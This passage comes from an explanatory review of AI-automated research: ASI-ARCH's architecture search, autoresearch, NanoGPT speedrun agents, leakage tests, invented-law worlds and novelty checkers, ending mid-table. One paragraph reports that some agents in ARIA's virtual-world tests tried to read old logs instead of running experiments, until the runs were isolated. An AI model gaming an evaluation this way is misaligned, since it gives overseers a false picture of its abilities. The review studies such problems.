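Longer tests can be erratic too. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet on average, and 0.47 of those points came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One test can therefore move the average by half the headline gain.

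Text prediction gives better evidence of a real gain, because each score averages over far more individual predictions. FusionGatedFIRNet had a lower perplexity than DeltaNet on WikiText (15.77 versus 17.00). All five finalists improved on DeltaNet on WikiText, and four of the five did on LAMBADA.

### Equal tokens, unequal computing

Every network in that comparison processed the same number of tokens, but Xu and colleagues measured that all five machine-made finalists needed more time and memory to do it. They identify these finalists only by number.

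| | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Five finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed (tokens per second) | 5,063 | 4,476 | 3,426 to 4,168 |
| Speed of reading a prompt (tokens per second) | 23,162 | 12,725 | 11,932 to 13,589 |
| Peak memory (gigabytes) | 11.4 | 11.3 | 16.3 to 22.8 |

In the time a finalist took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. Nobody has reported how much of the gain would remain if DeltaNet got that extra training. Xu and colleagues describe the finalists' training speed as in the same practical range as the baselines', and several finalists' prompt-reading speed as comparable to Mamba2's. Both descriptions are fair, but DeltaNet reads a prompt almost twice as fast. Better low-level code might reduce the difference. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem for Context-First DeltaNet by comparing models at equal computation instead of equal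 tokens.

### Does the search work twice?

Xu and colleagues also reran the whole search twice, with a different language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 120 results per run. The best fitness scores were 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3, and the best score so far followed a similar curve in both runs.

The reruns are useful evidence that the first run was not a fluke, but they don't settle how good the designs are, because fitness depends partly on the judge. In the first rerun, the best score reached 2.35 within 20 results and did not rise again until after the hundredth. A stronger check would be to train the reruns' winning designs at 1.3 billion weights, or to retrain the original five from new seeds.

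Another experiment compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH's best benchmark score was 35.0%, against 34.1% for OpenEvolve. But ASI-ARCH produced about 45 usable designs and OpenEvolve about ten. If the errors in the scores were independent, luck alone would put the best of 45 about half a point above the best of ten. Producing more usable designs is still an advantage, and ASI-ARCH also reached a much lower loss, 4.10 against 4.35.

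DeltaNet's loss was 4.39 in this comparison but 4.57 in the original search, although both times it had about 20 million weights and trained on a billion tokens. That gap is about as large as a typical winner's lead over DeltaNet. Something in the setup probably changed, so it is only safe to compare networks from the same experiment.

### Why earlier gains often failed to transfer

There were reasons to be cautious about architecture research well before language models were used in it. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar found that random search could match an elaborate method, which made random choice an obvious baseline.

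Narang and colleagues rebuilt many published changes to the transformer in one codebase (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. This suggests that many published gains depended on details of the original code.

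Some changes are useful outside the setting where they were found, including one discovered by an automated search. *Primer* used evolutionary search to find a squared version of a common activation function, a simple operation that a network applies to individual numbers. People later used the same function in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly.

Scale is another obstacle. Gundlach and colleagues (2025, cited in METR, 2026) found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the transformer.

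A search that relies on small networks can therefore miss the most valuable ideas as well as accept worthless ones. Suppose change A cuts the computing needed by 10% at every size. Change B saves nothing in the smallest network, but its advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in computing. A search on small networks will keep A and reject B. With 10,000 times more computing, A still saves 10%, while B cuts the requirement to about a fifth.

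### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a simple program in which a coding agent improves the training of a small language model. The agent edits one file, which contains the architecture, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). The program trains the model for five minutes and measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change.

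Karpathy let the agent run for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent found the changes in a 12-layer network, and they cut the training time of a 24-layer one from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

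That time is how long it takes to train a network to match the average score of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on 22 tests. GPT-2's original training took 168 hours, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes. By January 2026 Karpathy could train a network to match it in 3.04 hours, so the agent started from a training recipe that people had already improved a great deal.

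The result on the larger network is some evidence that the gains are not just selection noise, because the agent had not tuned its changes there. Nanochat, the project that supplied the model, requires improvements to work at several depths for the same reason. But the 11% improvement is for all 20 changes combined, so some of them may have contributed nothing.

It's less clear whether the changes would help anybody else. In an exchange with Karpathy on Hacker News, the commenter rfw300 asked whether autoresearch produces broadly useful ideas or "industrialized overfitting on a particular (model, dataset, hardware) tuple". Karpathy's best examples of changes that went beyond tuning came from a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. The agent had added two new components to the architecture, but only after he told it to look for ideas in the public code of the NanoGPT speedrun.

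Hardware can change which ideas work best. The New Guard, a small blog, ran 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop's graphics processor. Every sophisticated technique made the result worse, and only changes that made the model faster helped. This makes sense for a five-minute test, because a slow machine can train on only a little text in that time, and any extra calculation reduces that amount further. This was a single informal trial, but it shows how a fixed time limit makes the result depend on the machine.

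### Would ordinary tuning have done as well?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning (2026)* explains that this matters because an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture offers little that older tuning software doesn't. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Karpathy's task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They took 14 settings from his training file, including the number of layers and several learning rates, and let each method search for 24 hours of training time from three seeds. Lower scores are better.

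| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5 27B | All the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
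| Centaur, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Random search beat the Qwen agent when both could change only the 14 settings. The agent stayed close to where it began, while random search explored widely enough to find something better, even though 56% of its attempts ran out of memory. The agent did much better when it could edit the code, and using a stronger model helped more. But Opus 4.6, which could edit the whole program, only matched software that tuned the 14 settings.

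So most of the improvement available in this task did not require a new architecture. This doesn't show that agents can't find one, because a deeper change may bring little benefit in a five-minute run of a model with 50 million weights. People also gave the classical methods some help by choosing the ranges for the 14 settings.

The best result came from Centaur, which combines a classical method, CMA-ES, with a language model. CMA-ES keeps an explicit record of which regions of settings look promising, and the language model makes the proposal in 30% of trials. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the language model contributes knowledge about training while CMA-ES keeps track of the results.

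### The NanoGPT speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer record of gains that other people could check. Contestants race to train a network with 124 million weights on eight graphics processors of a fixed type until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. METR counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In the official history, four of these records are credited to AI agents, each with a human partner.

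METR rates none of these four as a deep idea, but says they looked much like recent human records. One agent system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anybody noticing. The public record leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many tries each success took.

In July, METR (2026) ran six agents itself, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. Every agent's best score improved during its run. But when METR retested the final programs, those from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were no faster than the starting point, so their apparent progress was selection noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though smaller than their scores during the run had suggested. METR thinks the competition's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

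METR also estimates that a 1% improvement would cost very roughly $2,500 if people made it, and finds that agents stop being cheaper than people after at most about $3,000 of spending. At the estimated human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%.

The largest experiments used another version of the competition, which fixes the architecture and counts training steps instead of time. They test whether agents can reliably improve an optimiser, so they are only indirect evidence about architecture. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes about 10,000 runs by two agents. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record it was measured against. The agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had one of them remove components and retune some settings,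 the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the additions had been making the result worse.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 further runs by 18 models with no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe from eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. The company estimates that a recipe would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. At that rate, if an agent submitted a hundred borderline recipes, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 10%.

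Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap to the latest human record of 2,600. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so the ranking contains some selection noise too. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, but Fable 5's gain was about ten times as large.

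The agents found broadly similar ideas but differed in how well they handled noise. The better ones repeated borderline tests with more seeds and later removed components that no longer helped. In about 60% of the runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the slightly wrong figure in its instructions. These checks make the gains in this experiment much more credible than a single best score would be.

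Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that the reported gains would carry over to a large model. But a speedrun result can scale up. Muon, an optimiser that people invented for the competition, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two models thousands of times larger than the network it was made for.

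## How can finding a principle be told from recombining known ideas?

A recombination joins published parts, whereas a principle explains why a design works and predicts results in cases nobody has tried yet. DeltaNet's designers had a principle in this sense, because they knew why recall in plain linear attention gets worse as its memory fills. With vectors of length 128, recall should get much worse once the memory holds more than about 128 associations, and doubling the vector length should roughly double that number. Someone who knew only that DeltaNet gets higher scores couldn't have made either prediction.

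Accurate predictions in familiar cases don't show that a system has found a principle. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately but had no representation of gravity, only a patchwork of regularities that happened to give the right answers. Djajadikerta contrasts this with the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. The equations also implied waves that nobody had detected, which later became the basis for radio.

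### People recombine too

People seldom invent every part of a new idea, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine do so. Darwin took ideas from geology and economics, and DeltaNet's designers took an old learning rule from signal processing. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Uzzi and colleagues analysed the references of 17.9 million papers and found that the most influential papers mostly combined earlier work in conventional ways and added a few unusual combinations.

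Recombining known ideas can also be valuable in itself. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, judges that AI systems in mathematics are "still mostly rehashing" techniques from the literature, including in some of their solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules. PathGateFusionNet, an ASI-ARCH design, looks combinational because it runs convolutions and a copy path alongside DeltaNet's memory. The early searches that chose filter sizes from a list were exploratory.

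Some researchers doubt that language models can manage the transformational kind. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that the models are good at generalising from data and rapidly improving at formal proof, but have no mechanism for abduction, which is coming up with a new explanation. Zahavy's example is general relativity, which Einstein formulated when there was little data to generalise from. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument about the physicist Max Planck, who assumed that energy comes in discrete amounts although nothing in classical mechanics allowed for it.

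The standard in these arguments is higher than architecture research needs. DeltaNet required no new axioms, yet a machine that had found it independently would have found a principle.

So the distinction still holds, but more narrowly. A designer who combines known ideas can also have found a principle, if they knew which fault the combination would correct and where the correction would stop helping.

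### Where ASI-ARCH's ideas came from

Xu and colleagues tried to trace the source of every component in ASI-ARCH's 1,773 designs. They prompted a language model to classify each component as coming from the knowledge base of about 100 papers, from the system's analysis of its own experiments, or from neither.

| Designs | Literature | Own experiments | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 winners | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
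| All others | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |

Xu and colleagues call the last group "originality" and think a low share is desirable in such a specialised field. The winners also relied mostly on gates and convolutions and rarely used exotic components, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. This may be partly because the judge's scale favoured gates.

The 10.1% could easily be too high as a measure of invention. The models that proposed the designs were trained on far more than 100 papers, so an idea could be missing from the knowledge base and still come from the literature. The figure could also be too low if the classifier matched a new mechanism to an old paper because their descriptions were similar.

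The share of decisions that came from the system's own experiments is more interesting, but it doesn't show whether the system found a principle. Suppose an experiment shows that a design loses information about nearby words, and the system responds by adding a convolution. That decision counts as coming from the experiment, even though convolutions are decades old. A system that had found a principle would make many decisions like this, but so would one that tried standard remedies until something worked.

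The difference between winners and losers is also less reliable than the table suggests. Another count in the same paper implies about three components per design, so the winners would contain only about 20 components from neither source. Some of those may be copies that one design inherited from another.

Xu and colleagues' one-sentence description of the method mentions no comparison with human judgement. Evidence from another task suggests caution about relying on a language model for this classification. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights saw two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the findings. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light.

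With the original names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give, when the experimenters used neutral names instead. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called.

The model probably wasn't relying only on its memory of the history, because its accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two episodes that the experimenters had constructed themselves. The names may also have told it what the quantities meant. Either way, its judgement depended heavily on labels, and another language model wrote the labels for ASI-ARCH's components.

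Tracing an idea properly would require the training data of the model that produced it, which OpenAI does not publish. Researchers can get around this by training models on data they control. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports experiments that varied the share of monofacts, facts that appear only once in the training data. A higher share consistently led to more discoveries, defined as true statements missing from the data. The researchers confirmed their framework on tasks in materials science and genomics. They also derive an exchange rate between discovery and hallucination, the production of false statements, because both require a model to go beyond its data. A model could make a discovery in this sense without finding a principle.

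Removing the literature makes its effect easier to measure. Genesys improved somewhat less without access to papers, so the papers helped, but the search still worked without them. In a milder change, Xu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 choose the papers for ASI-ARCH's knowledge base. The best fitness after 120 results was 2.55, compared with 2.52 when people chose the papers. Choosing the papers therefore needed little human expertise, though people had still written them.

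### Do the lessons work in other networks?

A principle should hold in designs other than the one it came from. Xu and colleagues had ASI-ARCH derive design rules from what its 105 winning variants of DeltaNet had in common. The system then used the rules to modify three other linear-time models. The scores are benchmark averages for networks with 340 million weights.

| Family | Gain | Original score | Modified score |
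|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 2.05 | 45.55 | 47.60 |
| HGRN2 | 0.14 | 47.67 | 47.81 |
| Mamba2 | 0.35 | 47.84 | 48.19 |

The gains on Mamba2 and HGRN2 are too small to mean much, since a single erratic test can move an average by more. Xu and colleagues also selected each modified network from several candidates, which tends to inflate the gain.

The gain on GLA is much larger, but GLA started well behind the others. Even after the change, it scored slightly lower than the other two did unchanged. The rules may have given GLA something the other two already had.

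Xu and colleagues offer much the same explanation. GLA's structure is close to DeltaNet's, so the rules fit it well, whereas Mamba2 and HGRN2 already contain several stabilising mechanisms that overlap with the rules. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if they had predicted the order of the gains.

Somebody could still test their explanation. If Mamba2 gains little because it already has the relevant mechanisms, removing them should make the rules help it much more. A useful control would give another system the same number of attempts on GLA and only the advice to add gates and convolutions. If it also gained two points, the 1,773 experiments would have added little to what any specialist could have suggested.

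For now, "portable trick" seems the better description. The rules that transferred were about routing, gating and stability, which people had studied for years, and Xu and colleagues found the delta rule itself hard to transfer. A trick can be portable without anyone understanding it. For example, the squared activation function that evolutionary search found for *Primer* later worked in the NanoGPT speedrun, though the search had produced no explanation for it.

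### Hiding the answer from the search

A system that proposes the right structure may have worked it out or read it somewhere. One way to find out is to remove information and run the search again. *Discovery or Recall?*, an unsigned web report, describes such experiments on a computing cluster at Yale. The experimenters admit they twice mistook a leaked answer for a discovery.

They used ShinkaEvolve, a program in which a language model repeatedly edits code, with later versions based on the better earlier ones. The code described quantum circuits, in which gates act on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Choosing the gates is much like choosing an architecture, because a training program then adjusts the numbers in the chosen arrangement.

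In one task, the circuit had to sort tic-tac-toe positions into three outcomes. Each of the nine squares had its own qubit, and a gate could join any three qubits. Eight of the 84 possible triples are winning lines. When the starter file listed these lines, all 916 three-qubit gates in the run were placed on them. This shows only that the models could use an answer they had been given.

The experimenters then removed the game's name and secretly renumbered the qubits. The instructions still listed which qubits had a direct hardware link, and from that list one can reconstruct the new board, apart from rotations and reflections:

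$$\text{ordinary: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 & 5 \\ 6 & 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{secret: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 8 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 & 2 \\ 5 & 7 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

A model that remembered the game might try 0, 4 and 8, a diagonal on the ordinary board. Those squares don't form a line on the secret board, so the memory misleads it. The positions and scores contain as much information as before, so a search that learned from its results could still find the true lines.

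A model could also hit some winning lines by accident if it preferred well-connected qubits. Only neighbouring squares have direct links. Of the 22 triples that contain two links, six are rows or columns, so a model with only this preference would hit a winning line 27% of the time. The diagonals, 1-0-6 and 4-0-5, contain no links. The experimenters called them the hidden lines and treated them as the decisive test.

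No model found either hidden line. Claude Haiku 4.5 put 35 of its 89 three-qubit gates on winning lines, Claude Sonnet 5 put none of 46 there, and GPT-5.6 Sol put 7 of 95. In a harsher version, with more rounds and no description of the data, GPT-5.6 Sol put 12 of 18 gates on true lines, but seven of the 12 were copies of one triple, 2-4-6, which later circuits had inherited from earlier ones. That triple is a diagonal on the ordinary board and happens to be a column on the secret one. When the experimenters counted each triple once, the score was 3 of 7, which could easily be chance.

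In one episode of the milder version, GPT-5.6 Sol relied on recall. It guessed from the task description that the task was about a three-by-three board, and over five rounds it placed eight gates on the lines of an ordinary board. Only one of these was a true line in the task. The circuits scored worse than its earlier ones, and it dropped the idea.

The failure is somewhat less damning than it looks, because a good score may not have required the winning lines. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.8% accuracy in the milder version with few gates on the lines, compared with 78.2% in the run that had the answer. However, a model that had guessed the game could have recovered the hidden lines by rebuilding the board from the list of links and reading off the diagonals, and no model did this.

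### One sentence about the data

A second task in *Discovery or Recall?* is a fairer test of reasoning, because the structure follows from logic instead of the rules of a game. Each record shows which of the 28 possible links exist in a network of eight nodes, and the circuit has to classify the network as connected or not. Renaming the nodes can't change the answer, so a good circuit should treat all eight qubits alike.

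In one version, GPT-5.6 Sol could read in the starter file that each of the 28 features acts on a fixed pair of qubits. At round 33, it noticed that eight things form $8 \times 7 / 2 = 28$ pairs, inferred that the records were probably networks, and proposed a fully symmetric circuit. That circuit had 26 adjustable numbers, compared with 146 in the starting one, and the run reached 96.0% accuracy.

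In the other version, the file did not explain the features. In 80 rounds each, none of the three models proposed a fully symmetric circuit, and the best accuracy was 90.0%. The models did propose smaller symmetries, such as sharing settings among the even-numbered qubits and among the odd-numbered ones. The experimenters conclude that these systems can "carry a stated premise one deductive step into a design" but don't recover the premise themselves.

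They attribute the difference to one sentence, but the second version also left out the number 28 and hid the program that encodes the data. Haiku and Sonnet never found the symmetry, even with the hint, so the contrast rests on one successful run and one unsuccessful run by GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model found the symmetry half the time regardless of the hint, this outcome would still occur one time in four.

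The second version also withheld information that a scientist would normally have. A person who saw only eight numbered wires and a score would have little to reason from. A better experiment would let the model look at the records and see whether it notices that they describe networks.

The conclusion still fits what is known about machine-designed architectures. The vector memory in Context-First DeltaNet was a short step of reasoning from a published idea, and the team corrected the order of its two updates after an experiment went badly.

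A third task measured nothing because the fixed parts of the program already solved it, so the best circuit under a score that rewarded small circuits had no gates. Before using a hidden structure to test a search, researchers need to check that the structure improves the score.

The larger difficulty with architecture is that researchers can delete a paper from a model's instructions but not from its memory. For this reason, Safdar and Saadeldin couldn't tell whether their Dublin agent had rediscovered known results or repeated them. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms. The risk, as the relativity example shows, is that a model can still recognise a famous idea from its form alone.

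### Worlds with invented laws

An AI system can't rely on memory if the right answer has never been written down. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha of ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and each has about five hidden rules.

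A scaffold called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments:

1. An Explorer makes the first observations.
2. A Theorist proposes several hypotheses and an experiment for each.
3. A Director picks the most useful one to test, or ends the search and submits a theory.
4. A Technician runs the experiment, and the cycle returns to the Theorist.

A fifth role condenses the records when they get too long. All the roles are prompts to the same kind of language model. A run can last up to 24 hours.

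In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds had some rules that no model found. The overall score rose sharply over about six months of model releases.

This is the best evidence in this section that language models can do more than recall what they have learned. Ordinary scientific intuition can mislead in these worlds, so a model has to notice that its expectations are wrong, design an experiment and revise its theory. An agent that could do this might also work out why an architecture fails.

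The scoring was generous, however. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model that finds all the rules in one run out of five would get full marks about half the time. They also did not subtract points for false rules, so a theory with three correct rules and ten wrong ones scored the same as one with only the three correct rules. This is a serious omission when judging a principle, because a theory with ten wrong rules would make many wrong predictions. They plan to add a penalty. Language models graded the theories, and people checked many of the results.

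A direct test of prediction would be simple to add. After submitting its theory, the model could predict the results of experiments it hadn't run, and the simulator could then run those experiments to check the predictions.

Rowstron and Chadha have kept the worlds' details secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how strange the laws are. An unfamiliar world could still have laws of a familiar type, such as a force that weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Finding that law would take inference, but no new concept. They also worry that if language models helped to write the worlds, the worlds might suit the way such models reason. A separate project, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), published its plans, prompts, answers and verdicts, which lets others check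 its work but means later models may learn from it.

Secrecy was not enough to protect the early runs, because some agents tried to read old logs within their reach instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating in a moral sense, since old logs are useful evidence, but they had to isolate the runs to get meaningful results.

### Models from before the discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, Asia Business Daily). He thinks a system that managed this would have artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes testing whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested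 a variant that uses a recent discovery the model should not know about yet.

The largest attempt so far to build a suitable model seems to be talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). General relativity was already well known by then, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Its makers suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the patent for xerography, but they don't report that it has rediscovered either.

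They did test whether such models could learn to program, which nobody could have read about in 1930. The models saw a few example Python programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved a small share of the problems, and that share grew slowly with more training. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In the most impressive one, a model saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This looks like an understanding of inverse operations, though a single lucky edit among 100 attempts could produce the same answer.

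Later information also leaked into the training. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, probably because some documents had wrong dates or modern introductions. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train it in conversation, which could pass on modern ways of thinking.

The model is also weaker than it should be because most of its training text comes from scanned pages, and the scanning software makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people. Simple corrections raised this to 70%.

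Leaks could therefore make an old-text model look more inventive than it is, and poor data could make it look less so. A failure means little unless the model can solve the ordinary problems of its own time, so researchers should test that first. For example, if a model trained on physics up to 1911 can't do the exercises in a 1911 textbook, its failure to find general relativity isn't evidence that it lacks creativity.

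Two smaller experiments have the same difficulty. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million weights whose astronomical training text placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements close to the idea that the Earth moves, but these were stray combinations of words. It couldn't sustain an explanation over several sentences, probably because it was so small.

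In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) taught arithmetic to models about the size of GPT-2 and tested whether they could discover zero. None could do so unaided. They improved substantially after seeing tens or hundreds of examples involving zero, and models that had first learned language needed about half as many examples. Both experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the ones that design architectures today, so the results are weak evidence of what those larger models can do.

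People can also give the answer away in the question. Einstein's crucial step was realising that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, and that gravity and acceleration might therefore be the same thing. An examiner who asks a model to consider how acceleration resembles gravity has supplied most of that step.

A cutoff test could also be about architecture. The transformer appeared in June 2017, when there was far more digital text than talkie's makers could collect from before 1931, and none of it needed scanning. The training data for a model limited to text from before that date would cover attention, which people had been adding to recurrent networks (networks that read one token at a time) since 2014. Researchers could ask the model why recurrent networks were slow to train and what to do about it, then build whatever it proposed. They would also have to ask what weaknesses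 to expect in its design. The model would match what the transformer's inventors did if it suggested keeping only attention and predicted that the computation needed would grow with the square of the text's length.

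## Can reviewers recognise new and sound machine-made research?

Few machine-made ideas can be checked against a known answer, so a reviewer has to read each one and judge whether it is new and whether it would work. Systems that produce hundreds of ideas usually have a language model screen them first, and people see only the ideas that pass.

### How a novelty check works

A novelty check tests whether a proposed idea already exists in the literature. Typically, a language model turns the idea into search queries, a database returns the titles and abstracts of similar papers, and a language model compares them with the idea. If a paper is too close, the system discards the idea or tries to write a better one.

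The details vary a lot. AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that writes complete research papers, searches for up to ten rounds and rejects an idea if it still hasn't reached a decision. CoI-Agent rejects an idea only if it is almost the same as a paper it has found. ARC measures how many keywords two texts share and uses no language model for this step.

A check that rejected everything would catch every old idea, so a fair test also has to count the new ideas it throws away. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested eight checks both ways. (This is Miri Liu of the University of Illinois, who is neither of the Lius behind the architecture searches.)

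For the old ideas, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 recent conference papers as new proposals. It rewrote each paper in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a version that started from a different theory and reordered everything. They gave each check one of these 380 proposals and a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. They then removed the original from the pool and ran the check again. A good check should now accept the proposal as new, because the pool no longer contains a match.

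For the new ideas, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 proposals based on 30 papers from late 2025. Another model selected proposals with at least one contribution that researchers published after March 2026 and no contributions that it could find in earlier papers. Rejecting one of these proposals counts as a false alarm.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the original | False alarms (of 400 new ideas) |
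|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from a Stanford idea generator | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| Check in the style of OpenNovelty | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The Stanford filter rejected every disguised paper, but it also rejected nearly everything else. ScholarEval rejected nothing. Liu and colleagues had to add a pass-or-fail rule to ScholarEval, ResearchAgent and AI Scientist-v2, which had none, so the figures for these three systems partly reflect the researchers' choices.

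Suppose a system produces 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are new. At the rates in the table, AI Scientist's check would remove all 950 old ideas but keep only 24 of the new ones. CoI-Agent's would keep 48 new ideas and let through about 30 old ones. The better check depends on how much work it takes to test an idea. ASI-ARCH needed only five or six GPU-hours to try a design in a small network. When testing takes so little computing, it makes sense to test 30 old ideas rather than lose 24 new ones.

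### Checking one claim at a time

Most good papers contain something old. Liu and colleagues therefore built their own check, ClaimNov, which divides a proposal into one to four claims and compares each with claims from earlier papers. A language model rates how fully an earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered), and the program converts the rating to a number $e$ between 0 and 1. It sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and calculates how far the literature covers the claim:

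$$a = \frac{e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}e_3 + \dots}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots}$$

Suppose there are only three matches, with ratings of 5, 3 and 1. Then $e$ is 1, 0.5 and 0, and $a = 1.25/1.75 = 0.71$. A plain average would give 0.5, so the formula gives one close match more weight than several distant ones. A stronger language model then reads all the claims and matches and decides whether the proposal as a whole is new.

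ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and only 1.5% of the new ideas. Its results were slightly better than CoI-Agent's, but the difference is not statistically significant after accounting for the many test cases that came from the same source paper. The list of claims seems to help, since the share of new ideas rejected rose from 1.5% to 11.8% when the final judge read the nearest abstracts instead.

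ClaimNov had a clearer advantage on proposals that were partly old. Liu and colleagues added one published contribution to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov passed 91 of the resulting proposals and CoI-Agent passed 76. But ClaimNov identified the source of the borrowed part in only 25 cases, while an ordinary keyword search ranked that paper first in 74.

The disguise test is also easier than real use, because the original was always among 20 papers and the check didn't have to find it among millions. A less artificial test gave a more worrying result. ClaimNov rejected only 18% of the machine-generated ideas that a labelling model had matched to an existing paper, while the version without the list of claims rejected 55%. The labels are noisy, so some of the matches may be wrong, but a check that catches 97% of deliberate copies may still miss many accidental ones.

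### Do machine judges agree with experts?

An idea can be absent from the literature and still be obvious. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested whether language models can tell such ideas from ones that are not obvious. They built RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer-science papers. For each question, language models read the earlier work behind it and wrote five questions of their own.

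In 50 cases, two human experts and two language models judged whether the authors' question or the best of five from GPT-5.5 was less obvious. The human experts didn't know which question came from the machine.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
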